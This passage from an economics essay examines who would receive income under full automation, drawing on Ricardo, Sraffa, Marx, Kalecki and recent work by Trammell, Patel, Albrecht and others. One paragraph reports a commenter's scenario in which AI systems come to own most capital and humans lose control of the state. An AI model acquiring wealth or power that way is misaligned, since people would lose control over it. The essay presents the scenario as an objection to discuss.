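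In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas offers evidence that such tastes exist. He describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on the person providing them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He expects spending to move there as machines make other things cheap, much as it moved from food to manufactures and then to services. A study he cites, by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, attributes over 75% of past shifts of this kind to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, Imas and Graelin Mandel found that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person and 21% to the value of one made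 with AI.

The experiment is the better evidence, because it compares human and machine work directly. We cannot tell from the spending figures whether buyers want human providers or just want services that, so far, only humans could provide. A rich family that hires a tutor may want a human tutor or may just want its children to learn. But we can infer little from a 44% premium on an art print about how people a hundred times richer would divide their spending. Imas predicts only that the labour share will not shrink to zero, not that it will stay near its current level.

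Forethought's essay then argues against its own example. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, and the land and minerals used in production will stay scarce, as well as human services. Mining already accounts for 1.2% of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. Countries at war and companies in court may keep buying more machine-made weapons and legal work, because each wants more than its opponent. Some people may always want more of other machine-made goods, such as extra years of life.

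Because people have limited time, demand for human services could fall even if people still liked them. Going to a play takes up an evening, so if machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might not watch human performers even if it were free. Similarly, a rich passenger might refuse a free ride from a human driver if a robot taxi were more comfortable.

New goods also matter. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that automation would soon give people all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they could use, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. This is the same race as in Ray and Mookherjee's example with n goods, except that here machines make the new goods.

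Trammell also argues in the interview that someone who never tires of what capital can buy has more reason to save than someone who would rather have another concert. In the long run, the savers own most of the wealth, so what they buy largely determines the labour share. Suppose everyone devotes half of their consumption spending to human services, which require only labour. If owners consume all their income, the labour share is 50%. If they instead reinvest 90% of their income in machines built by machines, the labour share is 9%, although nobody's tastes have changed. Imas replies that returns would fall if people had enough of what capital produces, and owners would then consume more. That seems right for owners who save to consume later, but not for those who accumulate wealth for its own sake.

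So a taste for human services could keep many people in work without giving labour a large share of income. Whether this happens depends partly on who owns the capital and how much of their income the owners spend.

### From capital's share to its owners

In the automated machine–corn economy, technology fixes the profit rate at 100% but does not determine who owns the 72 machines, so the profits could go to one person or be split among 72.

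Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), argue that ownership would become extremely concentrated under full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that inequality tends to grow until wars or other shocks interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. In their view, when production needs workers, the more capital the rich accumulate, the less each machine earns and the more each worker earns. Similarly, if a few families own every oasis in a desert and keep digging new ones, the price of water eventually falls by more than the quantity rises, and the people who drink it gain.

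Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that if capital had been able to sustain growth without labour, better technology should have kept raising the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. Piketty's main evidence was that capital was unusually scarce in mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, and its share of income was unusually low. If capital does not easily replace labour, scarcity should have raised that share. Trammell and Patel offer other explanations for the low share, including heavy government regulation of capital at the time.

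Full automation would remove the correction. Suppose two people start with 36 machines each in the machine–corn economy. The first reinvests half of the profits and the second reinvests all of them. The first person's stock of machines grows by 50% a period and the second's by 100%, so after ten periods the second person owns 95% of the machines. The saving does not lower the profit rate, and there are no rising wages to help the first person catch up.

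Wealth in the United States is already more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital paid the same return, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because they think housing, where the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth, would gain little from automation. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%.

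Unequal access to investments could widen the gap further. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Much of their value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, so large investors who can afford to investigate buy in early, while small savers have to wait until the companies go public. Trammell was less worried in the later interview. He said that private companies account for well under 20% of the value of sizeable American companies, that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public, and that AI might make going public cheaper.

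Unequal returns can divide people into capitalists and workers even if they are equally patient and earn the same wage. Suppose everyone adds to their savings only if those savings earn more than 5% a year. People with access to the best investments earn 8% and keep accumulating. Everyone else earns 3% on bank deposits, spends their savings and comes to depend on wages. This applies Ray and Mookherjee's patience condition to the return each person can get instead of one return for the whole economy. Under full automation, the second group would depend on wages while the wage share of income was going to zero.

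Inheritance would matter more too. Most people now build wealth by saving from their wages, and a family that loses its fortune can start again by working. If almost no income came from work, a child's wealth would depend on what the parents had and how much of it they passed on. Extravagant heirs have broken up many large fortunes, but trusts can stop heirs from spending the capital, and Trammell and Patel expect more families to use them.

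Much the same would happen between countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could use imported equipment and know-how to make their plentiful, underused labour more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, a country with ten times as much capital per person as another would stay about ten times as rich, provided both reinvested the same share of their profits. Oil or minerals would help some poor countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

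### Albrecht's reply

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but doubts that the share would approach 100%. He says it could if capital and labour were perfect substitutes, so that labour became worthless, or if capital grew for ever while labour kept some value.

The first route also works through growth in capital. In the earlier farm example with perfect substitutes, the wage stayed at 1 bushel, and the labour share fell only because the number of machines grew. Whether capital's share approaches one therefore depends on whether capital keeps growing.

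For that to happen, Albrecht argues, the return on one more machine must always exceed depreciation plus the return that savers require. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each machine has to earn more than 33% of its price every year, however many there already are. This is in effect the patience condition that Ray and Mookherjee assume. Albrecht doubts that it holds, and thinks fast progress in AI makes it especially hard to meet because last year's equipment becomes obsolete.

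Capital can accumulate even when it depreciates quickly. A machine in the machine–corn economy wears out completely in one period, but it makes two new ones first. Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle to accumulation than wear. If chips are cheaper next year, this year's chip loses value but still works, and next year's savings will buy more chips. Albrecht's stronger point is that returns may fall once land or energy runs short. The theorem rules this out by assuming that machines and robots can produce everything except human labour.

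He also notes that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1, too low for the labour share to fall as capital accumulates. Ray and Mookherjee's theorem does not require a high elasticity between machinery and work in each industry. The labour share can vanish even if factories need a fixed amount of work for every machine, provided robots can do that work. The past estimates, on which Trammell and Patel also rely, come from economies where robots could not do it.

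Albrecht's last objection is to the tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose. If savers insist on 4% after tax, investments taxed at 20% have to earn 5% before tax. People save less until capital is scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have less capital to work with, so they produce less and earn lower wages. The easier it is for capital to accumulate or move abroad, the more of the tax falls on workers. He concludes that the tax would fail under the same assumptions that produce the inequality spiral.

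This is a serious problem while production still needs people, but it does not apply under full automation. In the automated machine–corn economy, the profit rate before tax is 100% whatever the tax. A 20% tax on profits lowers the rate owners receive to 80%, and they may reinvest less, which slows growth. But the highest wage stays at 1.67 bushels, because the machines a worker saves are worth as much as before. As long as firms keep making some machines without people, owners cannot pass the tax on to workers.

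### Would today's owners keep their property?

Trammell and Patel assume that people who own capital when full automation arrives, or their heirs, can keep it. A reader disputes this in a comment on their essay, arguing that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that existing owners may not hold, and that AI systems would know better than people which of them to buy. The commenter expects AIs to end up owning most capital and the human share to fall to roughly zero. Humans could lose control of the state at the same time, because governments would no longer need people to staff offices and armies.

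Trammell and Patel do consider whether democracy would survive once most people's work had little economic value. They argue that power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed in production, and that ordinary people might keep enough destructive power to demand a say. The commenter replies that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a government would have a strong reason to disarm a population that could use them.

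The commenter's forecast that AIs will own nearly everything requires more than full automation, since machines that can do every job need not have a legal right to property or want any. But the objection does show that the forecast of dynasties assumes secure property rights. Two owners can compound their fortunes for ten periods only if courts and police protect their claims throughout, even though owners in the machine–corn economy contribute no work to the harvest. Even if humans still controlled governments, voters with almost no capital could choose to tax or redistribute it. Wars and expropriation have broken up concentrated wealth before, and the price equations do not rule out their doing so again.

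## Who collects the rents when machines can be copied but land, energy and chips cannot?

So far, land in the machine–corn economy has been free, and the owners of the machines received the whole harvest when machines did all the work. But machines can make more machines and not more land, so if farms or factories run short of land, landowners can claim part of what the machines produce. When Ricardo reconsidered the effects of machinery in 1821, he had landlords in mind as well as capitalists and workers.

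### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefited landlords, capitalists and workers alike. He reasoned that if stocking makers dismissed workers, the capital that had paid them would be used to employ them making something else, and everyone would enjoy cheaper stockings. In the third edition of his *Principles*, he kept this view for landlords and capitalists but gave it up for workers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that the distress of handloom weavers changed his mind. The weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820 as power looms spread. The evidence is mostly timing, since Ricardo had rejected a similar argument about machinery in 1817, two years before he entered Parliament, where the weavers' complaints were hard to miss.

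Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000 who farms and manufactures necessities. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead.

| | Food and necessities produced | Machine built | Profit consumed | Left for next year's wages |
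|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | £15,000 | none | £2,000 | £13,000 |
| Year of building | £7,500 | £7,500 | £2,000 | £5,500 |
| Later years | £7,500 | none | £2,000 | £5,500 |

The capitalist is as rich as before and still consumes £2,000 a year, but can now employ only 42% as many workers.

The example does not explain why the capitalist would adopt the machine, since profits are no higher. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, offer a reason by adding three grades of land and a machine that works only on the middle grade. The first farmers to use it earn more than the usual 10%. Others then bid for the same land until the rent takes up the whole gain. The profit rate returns to 10% because it depends on the worst land in use, where nothing has changed. If the machine yields 1,000 units of corn more than it needs to cover its costs, landlords' income rises from 1,100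 units to 2,100, while employment falls from 13,000 workers to 5,500.

Landlords could restore the lost jobs through their spending. Ricardo pointed out that a landlord who keeps many servants employs more people than one who buys fine furniture. In Freni and Salvadori's version, landlords would have to receive 8,250 more units of rent, and spend them all on goods made by hand, to bring back the 7,500 lost jobs.

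Ricardo did not want governments to discourage machinery. He expected inventions to spread gradually and savings from higher incomes to create new jobs. He also feared that discouraging machinery would send capital abroad, where it would employ nobody at home. Machinery used at home would always employ some workers, he argued, because it "cannot be worked without the assistance of men", but this would no longer be true under full automation.

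John Ramsay McCulloch complained that the new chapter had done "a very serious injury" to political economy. Ricardo replied on 30 June 1821, in a letter included in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo* (2005). He took up McCulloch's example of a manufacturer who gets 10,000 yards of cotton as profit out of 100,000. If an everlasting machine makes just those 10,000 yards, the owner loses nothing, but the cloth that used to pay the workers no longer exists. In the same letter, Ricardo said that if machinery did all the work, only capitalists could consume, and they would have to "buy or hire a machine". He did not mention landlords here, but they could hire machines out of their rents.

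### Samuelson's robot

Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, showed that machinery can reduce both wages and output even when every market clears. He used the example of a robot that does one man's work. The argument needs fixed land and a subsistence wage, and some invented numbers can show what each contributes. Suppose 400 acres produce

Harvest = 2 × √(400 × work)

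where work is the number of people and robots together. With 400 people, the harvest is 800 bushels. One more worker would add about 1 bushel, so the wage is 1 bushel, and landowners receive the other 400. Let 1 bushel also be what a person needs to live and raise a family. A robot costs 0.64 bushels to build and lasts one period, and its owner requires a return of 25%, so it rents for 0.8 bushels. Owners add robots until one more would add only 0.8 bushels to the harvest, which happens when people and robots together number 625.

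| | People | Robots | Wages | Rent | Interest | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 800 |
| Robots arrive | 400 | 225 | 320 | 500 | 36 | 856 |
| Population adjusts | 0 | 625 | 0 | 500 | 100 | 600 |

(Total income leaves out the corn that replaces worn-out robots, which is 400 bushels in the last row. Marx, in *Theories of Surplus Value*, criticised Ricardo for forgetting this part of the product when he divided the whole of it into wages, profits and rent.)

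When the robots arrive, total income rises by 56 bushels and rent by 100, while the wage drops to 0.8 bushels. This happens because the amount of land is fixed. If land were free, farmers would spread the extra work over more acres, and robots would not reduce what each worker adds to output.

The last row depends on Ricardo's assumption that the number of workers adjusts until the wage equals subsistence. Robots hold the wage at 0.8 bushels, which is too little to raise a family, so in this extreme case the population dies out. Rent and interest rise from 400 bushels to 600, but total income falls from 800 to 600. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought that an invention worth adopting could not reduce total output in an efficient economy, but Samuelson answered that it can if it also reduces the number of people.

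Few economists now assume that population follows wages in this way. Without that assumption, the middle row shows the lasting result, and Wicksell is right about output but Ricardo still is about wages.

### When farms run short of land

Economists call Ricardo's rent on better land differential rent. If all land is equally good and all of it is in use, owners collect scarcity rent instead. This rent depends on what buyers will pay for corn, or on what it costs to grow more corn without more land. Samuelson (1958), in *Factor Price Determination by Supply and Demand*, explains that where land has no other use, its price is high because corn is expensive, not the other way round.

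Sraffa wrote a price equation for each grade of land, with its rent as an extra unknown, and assumed that the worst grade in use pays no rent. Where all land is alike, farmers may use two methods side by side, one of which yields more corn per acre but costs more per bushel before rent. The rent is then the amount that makes both methods cost the same per bushel. Which lands and methods farmers need depends on how much corn the economy produces. *One Theory or two* (2002) lists that quantity, along with the amount of each quality of land, among the things that classical economists took as given.

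In the automated machine–corn economy, a bushel takes 0.3 machines to grow and machine owners earn 100% profit on them, so a bushel sells for 0.6 machines when land is free. Suppose all the farmland is in use, and the only other way to grow corn is in indoor farms that need no land but use 1.5 machines a bushel. Once demand is just high enough to make indoor farming worthwhile, a bushel sells for 2 × 1.5 = 3 machines. Growing a bushel outdoors still costs 0.6 machines, including profit, so farmers bid against each other for land until landowners receive the other 2.4 machines, or 80% of the price.

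The profit rate is still 100%, because making machines takes no land. But a machine is now worth 0.33 bushels instead of 1.67. If the economy has 72 machines and harvests 120 bushels, as before, landowners receive 96 bushels and machine owners receive 24. Workers also lose, because the highest wage in the machine shops is still the price of one machine, which now buys only 0.33 bushels.

Better indoor farms would reverse much of this. If they needed only 0.5 machines a bushel, corn would cost 1 machine and rent would be 40% of the price. Landowners can therefore charge no more than their land saves compared with the best reproducible alternative.

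### When machine shops run short of sites

Scarce land has a different effect if people need it to make machines. Suppose machine shops can operate only on certain sites, perhaps near water and ore, and rent for the sites takes 25% of a machine's price:

p = (1 + r) × 0.5p + 0.25p

The price cancels out, leaving 1 + r = 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5, so the profit rate falls from 100% to 50%. Competition brings corn farms down to 50% too, even if their own land is free. With 72 machines and 120 bushels of corn, the harvest divides as follows:

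| Site rent as a share of a machine's price | Profit rate | Machine owners (bushels) | Landowners (bushels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 120 | 0 |
| 25% | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 40% | 20% | 40 | 80 |
| 47.5% | 5% | 11 | 109 |

If a machine shop needs the same site whether or not it employs people, the highest wage stays at 1.67 bushels in every row, because a worker still saves half a machine and using a machine for a period still costs 3.33 bushels. Owners of machines and owners of land now compete over distribution, much as owners and workers did before. The price equation allows any division in the table, so something else has to determine which one occurs.

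Saving could raise rents at the expense of profits. If the number of sites limits the number of machines, owners who want to reinvest their profits have to bid against each other for sites. They keep bidding while the profit rate is above the lowest return they will accept. If they will accept 5%, the outcome is the one in the last row, where landowners receive about nine tenths of the harvest. In Ray and Mookherjee's theorem, patient savers eventually reduce the labour share to zero. Here the same patience would transfer most of capital's income to landowners.

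Ricardo expected profits to fall as a growing population had to farm poorer land. He blamed wages, which rise when food becomes harder to grow (Liu 2025, *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*). Under full automation, scarce land can reduce profits without affecting wages.

### Does automation have to raise rents?

As machinery spread in Britain, rent fell from about 20% of national income in 1770 to 10% in 1860, according to estimates used in *The Ricardian System and the Industrial Revolution* (Fiaschi and Signorino, 2024). The profit share was steady until 1800 and then rose, at the expense of both wages and rents. Fiaschi and Signorino argue that Ricardo was right to expect firms to replace workers when machines became relatively cheap, but wrong about why machines would become so. Wages hardly rose in those decades, but machines became cheaper, partly because other machines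 now made them.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models when automation raises the rent on something in fixed supply. Suppose people have 100 units of resources. They put some into making an automated good and use the rest directly, and they spend as much on land as on the resources they use directly. If the good takes 40 units, 60 are left for direct use, so total rent is 60. Suppose automation then halves the resources needed to make each unit of the good. If people buy no more of it than before, it takes 20 units and rent rises to 80. If they buy three times as much, it takes 60 units and rent falls to 40. Rent therefore rises only if the good takes fewer resources in total, which leaves people more to spend on land.

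The automated good in this model uses no land. But AI needs sites for data centres and power stations, so buying more of it could raise rents directly, as with the machine shops. Neither the model nor British history rules out a large rent share under full automation, but a fixed supply of land is not enough to produce one.

Rising rents would not necessarily increase inequality. Trammell and Patel expected housing, where poorer Americans hold much of their wealth, to gain little from automation. But if land became the main scarce input, some of those homeowners would do better than owners of machines. In one of Song's simulations, dividing land equally halves inequality if the people with the most land also have the most of everything else, but creates inequality where there was none if they have the least.

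### Chips, power and patents

People can build more chip factories and power stations, so chips and electricity are not scarce in the way land is. As with Ricardo's barns and drains, most of the price of electricity is profit on equipment and payment for fuel and work. Only the advantage of a particular site, such as a windy hill or a river suited to turbines, earns a lasting rent. But new factories and power stations take years to build, so when demand jumps, the owners of existing ones earn much more than usual until the new ones open. The economist Alfred Marshall called such temporary income quasi-rent.

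Even a stock of chips that never grew could lose its rent. In a simulation by Song, demand for the automated good is fixed while each chip does more and more work, and the chips' total rent falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another simulation, a limit on total output continues to constrain production however productive the chips become, and rent rises from 446 to 607. A permanent shortage of electricity might have that effect. The chips in the first simulation could also keep their rent if demand for AI, instead of staying fixed, grew as fast as the chips improved.

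Patents and market power can make something scarce even though copying it would cost little. Suppose making a machine without people takes 0.7 machines by an old method that anyone can use, and 0.5 by a newly patented one. The old method yields a profit rate of 1 ÷ 0.7 − 1, or 43%. The patent holder can charge a royalty of up to 29% of a machine's price before firms return to the old method. At that royalty, everyone else still earns 43%. The royalty enters the price equation in the same way as site rent, but it ends when the patent does or when someone finds a better method.

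Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models robots and AI separately. Robots earn a competitive return because investors can always have more built, while the owners of AI models collect a licence fee. In a country that imports its AI, the fee goes abroad. If the fee is about an eighth of output, as Wossnig assumes, foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the capital stock. If it instead grows with automation to a quarter or more, they end up with almost all of it. The simulation cannot show which assumption is better, because that depends on how easily rivals can match the leading models.

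The three theories classify these incomes differently:

| Source of income | Marginal productivity theory | Sraffa's theory | Marx's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and natural sites | The marginal product of land | The cost saved over the worst land or costliest method in use | Surplus value that landowners take from capitalists |
| Chips and power in short supply | A high marginal product that falls as supply grows | A temporary departure from equal profit rates | Extra surplus value until competitors catch up |
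| Patents and market power | A price above marginal cost | A lasting departure from equal profit rates | Surplus value taken from buyers through a monopoly price |

Marginal productivity theory separates payments for scarce inputs from payments for the power to exclude rivals. A chip used in one place cannot be used elsewhere, so its rental reflects what it adds to output. Because any number of producers can use the same design at once, its royalty reflects only the owner's right to refuse them permission. Sraffa's equations describe prices after competition has equalised profit rates. They can include a royalty of known size, but they determine only its upper limit.

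Marx traced all of these incomes to the surplus labour of workers. In *Opposition to the Economists (Based on the Ricardian Theory)*, a chapter of his notebooks, he credited an anonymous pamphlet of 1821 with an important advance on Ricardo because it treated profit, rent and interest alike as surplus labour. On this view, landlords and patent holders compete for value that workers have created, perhaps in other industries. This account is coherent while people work, and it resembles Milanovic's explanation of profits in automated firms. Under full automation, however, the theory has the same difficulty with rent as with profit. There would be no surplus value to redistribute, yet landowners in the machine–corn economy could still receive 96 of the 120 bushels.

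### Chipmakers and model developers

Much of the income from AI now goes to Nvidia, which designs the chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026 and net income of $65.3 billion. Its products cost about 25% of revenue to make, and research and other operating expenses took another 8%, leaving an operating profit of 67% of revenue. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) attributes 93% of the revenue to data centres.

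Developers of AI models also have large revenues, but they keep much less as profit. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the September quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Yet it returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). MarketWatch attributes the loss to the cost of computing, and Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) puts the company's upcoming compute bill at $895 billion.

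In Ricardo's theory of rent, farmers bid against each other for the best land until the landlord has all the extra profit. AI developers bid against each other for chips in a similar way, but the supply of chips can grow, unlike the supply of land. Nvidia's profits could be quasi-rent from a shortage, monopoly rent from designs that rivals cannot match, or both. A shortage alone should ease as supply grows, but when Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) rose from 73.4% to 74.8%. Either demand grew at least as fast as supply or buyers had few good alternatives, and we can't tell which from its accounts. Once competitors have enough chips to sell, market power is the better explanation if Nvidia's margins stay near 75%, while a fall would mean the income was mostly quasi-rent.

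The developers' losses are weaker evidence about who will collect the income later. A company whose sales have grown twelvefold in a year has to pay for computing and train new models before most of its future customers arrive. If its models stayed well ahead of its rivals', it could eventually charge for them as a patent holder does, and more of the income would move from chipmakers to developers. If several developers keep matching each other, competition will hold their prices down, and much of the gain will go to the businesses and people who use AI.

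Full automation would shorten chip shortages, because machines could design the chips and build the factories. Nvidia's quasi-rents would then disappear sooner, though any patents would still protect its designs. Self-copying machines would be less of a threat to the owners of land, ore and the best places to generate power, since every extra machine would need some of what they own.

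## Who buys the output if hardly anyone earns a wage?

Machine owners and landowners can divide the income from automated production only if somebody buys the output. Alongside his argument about surplus value, Milanovic writes that it is unclear who could buy the much larger output of a fully automated economy, since workers are also customers and it would pay almost no wages. In his view, demand would then fall short and the profit rate would go to zero, even if the labour theory of value is wrong. He thinks only a growing labour-intensive sector or massive redistribution to people without work could prevent this.

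Milanovic claims that demand must fail. A weaker claim is that it may fail while the economy is automating. Demand could also hold up even if most people could afford nothing.

### Kalecki's profit identity

A reader answered Milanovic in a comment, using the accounting of the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. Leave out government and foreign trade. The economy's income consists of profits P and wages W. Its output consists of investment goods I, capitalists' consumption Ck and workers' consumption Cw. Income equals the value of output, so

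P + W = I + Ck + Cw

If workers spend everything they earn, W equals Cw, and what remains is

P = I + Ck

Profits equal investment plus capitalists' consumption. Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, also derived this result from Marx's division of the economy into departments, which here produce investment goods, luxuries and workers' goods. Firms that make workers' goods recover their wage bill by selling part of their output to their own workers. The rest of their output is their profit, and they can sell it only to workers in the other two departments, so their profit equals those workers' wages. Adding the profits of the other two departments to these wages gives the value of all investment goods and luxuries, which is therefore equal to total profit.

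Wages cancel out of total profit because firms as a group pay them as a cost and get them back as sales. In the machine–corn economy before automation, workers earned and bought 90.9 bushels. The profit of 29.1 bushels came from the owners' own purchases.

An identity does not show what causes what. Kalecki argued that spending determines profits, because capitalists can decide how much to invest and consume next year but not how much they will sell.

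If every firm in the machine–corn economy automates at once, and the owners keep consuming 29.1 bushels and add no machines, their profit is still 29.1 bushels. But corn sales fall from 120 bushels to 29.1, and producing that corn and the replacement machines takes only about 17 of the 40 machines. Ricardo's cotton manufacturer likewise kept the same profit but made no cloth for the workers. Milanovic is therefore wrong that profits must vanish along with wages, but output could fall a long way if owners did not spend more than before.

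Kalecki (1971) gave a fuller version in *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy 1933-70*, in which profits after tax equal investment plus capitalists' consumption, the government's deficit and the export surplus, minus workers' saving. So a government that borrowed to support people without work would also raise profits.

### An economy that sells only to its owners

Suppose the automated economy with 72 machines, where the profit rate is 100% and a machine sells for 1.67 bushels, also produces a luxury, yachts. A yacht takes 12 machines and no people to build, so it sells for 40 bushels. The owners spend half their profits on 20 bushels of corn and one yacht, and the other half on additional machines.

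| Industry | Machines used up | Output | Sales (bushels) | Profit (bushels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 6 | 20 bushels | 20 | 10 |
| Yachts | 12 | 1 yacht | 40 | 20 |
| Machines | 54 | 108 machines | 180 | 90 |
| Total | 72 | | 240 | 120 |

Of the 108 new machines, 72 replace those that wore out and 36 expand the stock. The owners spend their whole profit of 120 bushels, 60 on corn and the yacht and 60 on the extra machines, and firms sell everything they make. The 50 former workers, who used to eat 90.9 bushels, get nothing. Demand, as economists use the word, means what people pay for, not what they need, so it can be strong while masses of people are destitute.

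It does require owners to keep spending. Suppose they decide that 72 machines are enough, but still want only 20 bushels and one yacht. Supplying those goods and replacing worn-out machines now takes 36 machines. Profit falls to 60 bushels, which is still 100% on the machines in use but only 50% on all the machines they own. With 36 machines idle, the owners can also put off buying replacements, so the machine shops lose more orders. Kalecki described a similar spiral, in which cautious capitalists invest less, more equipment falls idle, and they become more cautious still. He saw no reason why the economy should then return to its old growth path rather than stop growing.

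### Machines built to build machines

The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in 1894 that an economy could prosper with very little consumption. Luxemburg quotes him in *The Accumulation of Capital* as saying that production creates its own market, and that total demand can grow even while society consumes less. As technology advances, he wrote, firms' demand for machines and materials overshadows workers' demand for consumer goods. In one of his numerical examples, the wage bill shrinks by 25% a year, which would leave about 6% of it after ten years.

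The extreme case is the automated machine–corn economy when its owners reinvest all their profits and nobody grows any corn.

Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist who wanted to show that capitalism could not expand indefinitely on its own, thought Tugan-Baranovsky's argument absurd. She asked for whose sake coal mines would expand to supply ironworks, which would expand to supply machine builders. She called the process an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air" and accused him of mistaking arithmetic for evidence. She also cited Karl Kautsky, who said that making machines seemed independent of consumption only to people who looked at the old industrial countries. Hundreds of firms, from cotton growers to railway builders, might contribute to a single shirt, but their purpose was still to make the shirt. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, agreed with Tugan-Baranovsky that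 production widens its own market, but counted the level of consumption among the proportions that an economy has to get right.

Kalecki thought both Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg were partly right. Capitalism exists to make profits, so producing coal and steel to produce more coal and steel makes as much sense as baking bread if it is profitable. But Tugan-Baranovsky showed only that enough investment would keep demand up, and never explained why capitalists would invest that much. *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) compares this condition to a tacit pact among capitalists. Kalecki thought Luxemburg was wrong to treat investment as a decision of the whole capitalist class, which would see that there was no final market and hold back. He still valued her doubts, because nothing guarantees steady growth. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) reads her as a theorist of too little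 investment rather than too little consumption, which brings her closer to Kalecki.

Full automation would remove a practical obstacle to Tugan-Baranovsky's economy, since machines could multiply without a workforce to feed. Luxemburg's question about the purpose of this production would remain, but for owners who accumulate wealth for its own sake, accumulation would be purpose enough. Governments might also buy weapons. Luxemburg counted government purchases among the outside markets that capitalism needs, and Kalecki thought that by 1968 arms spending had made them even more important.

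### What the theories assume about saving

Marx distinguished between producing surplus value and selling the goods that contain it, and said that society's power to consume limits sales. In his numerical scheme, which Luxemburg criticised, capitalists reinvest half of their surplus value every year. Kalecki points out that Marx never developed a theory of why they would. Demand can therefore fall short under the labour theory of value, but the theory does not predict whether it will.

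Sraffa's price equations take the quantities produced as given. They yield a profit rate of 100% whether the owners use all 72 machines or leave half of them idle, so predicting how much the economy will produce requires an additional theory of investment.

Marginal productivity theory usually assumes that the economy uses all its resources. If people want to save more than firms want to invest, the interest rate falls until firms borrow the difference, so the income that owners do not consume is spent on machines. Milanovic says that demand would fail in a neoclassical world too, but this follows only if owners consume and invest little of their income and interest rates do not correct this. Kalecki rejected the idea that the interest rate brings saving and investment into balance. He argued that investment creates the saving that pays for it, whatever the interest rate.

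Self-replicating machines are another reason to doubt that demand must fail. An owner with a complete set could use them to produce corn, yachts and more machines without selling anything. But most owners would probably hold shares in specialised firms, which do need customers.

### Firms that dismiss each other's customers

Demand could still fail during the transition. Farms lose their customers as soon as firms dismiss workers, but owners may take years to decide how to spend the extra profit, and farm machinery can't be used to make other things they may want, such as yachts. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) adds that competition can make firms automate more than is good for their own profits. In its model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the cost savings, but the worker then spends less at every firm in the sector. With seven equal firms, the one that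 automated bears only a seventh of the lost sales.

In one of their numerical illustrations, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.30 per task, so each replacement saves 0.70. Workers spend half their income on the sector's goods, and a dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost wage, so each dismissal reduces the sector's sales by 0.35. Integrating AI also gets harder as firms automate more, which adds a cost that rises steadily from zero for the first task to 1 for the last.

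| Firms in the sector | Tasks automated | Rise in total profits (% of the original wage bill) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

A single firm stops after automating 35% of tasks, because automating the next one would cost as much in lost sales and integration as it would save in wages. When there are very many firms, they automate twice as much, and the lost sales cancel the entire gain. Foreseeing this does not help them, because a firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals dismiss workers.

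The model supports a narrower claim than Milanovic's. In the baseline version, prices drop until everything sells, so output does not fall and the damage is lower wages and profits. This version also assumes that owners spend none of their income on the sector's goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem persists when owners spend some of it there. In a version where firms share profits with their workers, the problem disappears only if workers receive all the profits and spend all their income in the sector. But money that owners spend elsewhere, such as on data centres, is another sector's revenue. Supermarkets and restaurants could therefore fall into the trap while the economy as a whole did not. A general slump would require owners to leave a large part of their new income unspent.

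### Two models of saving after automation

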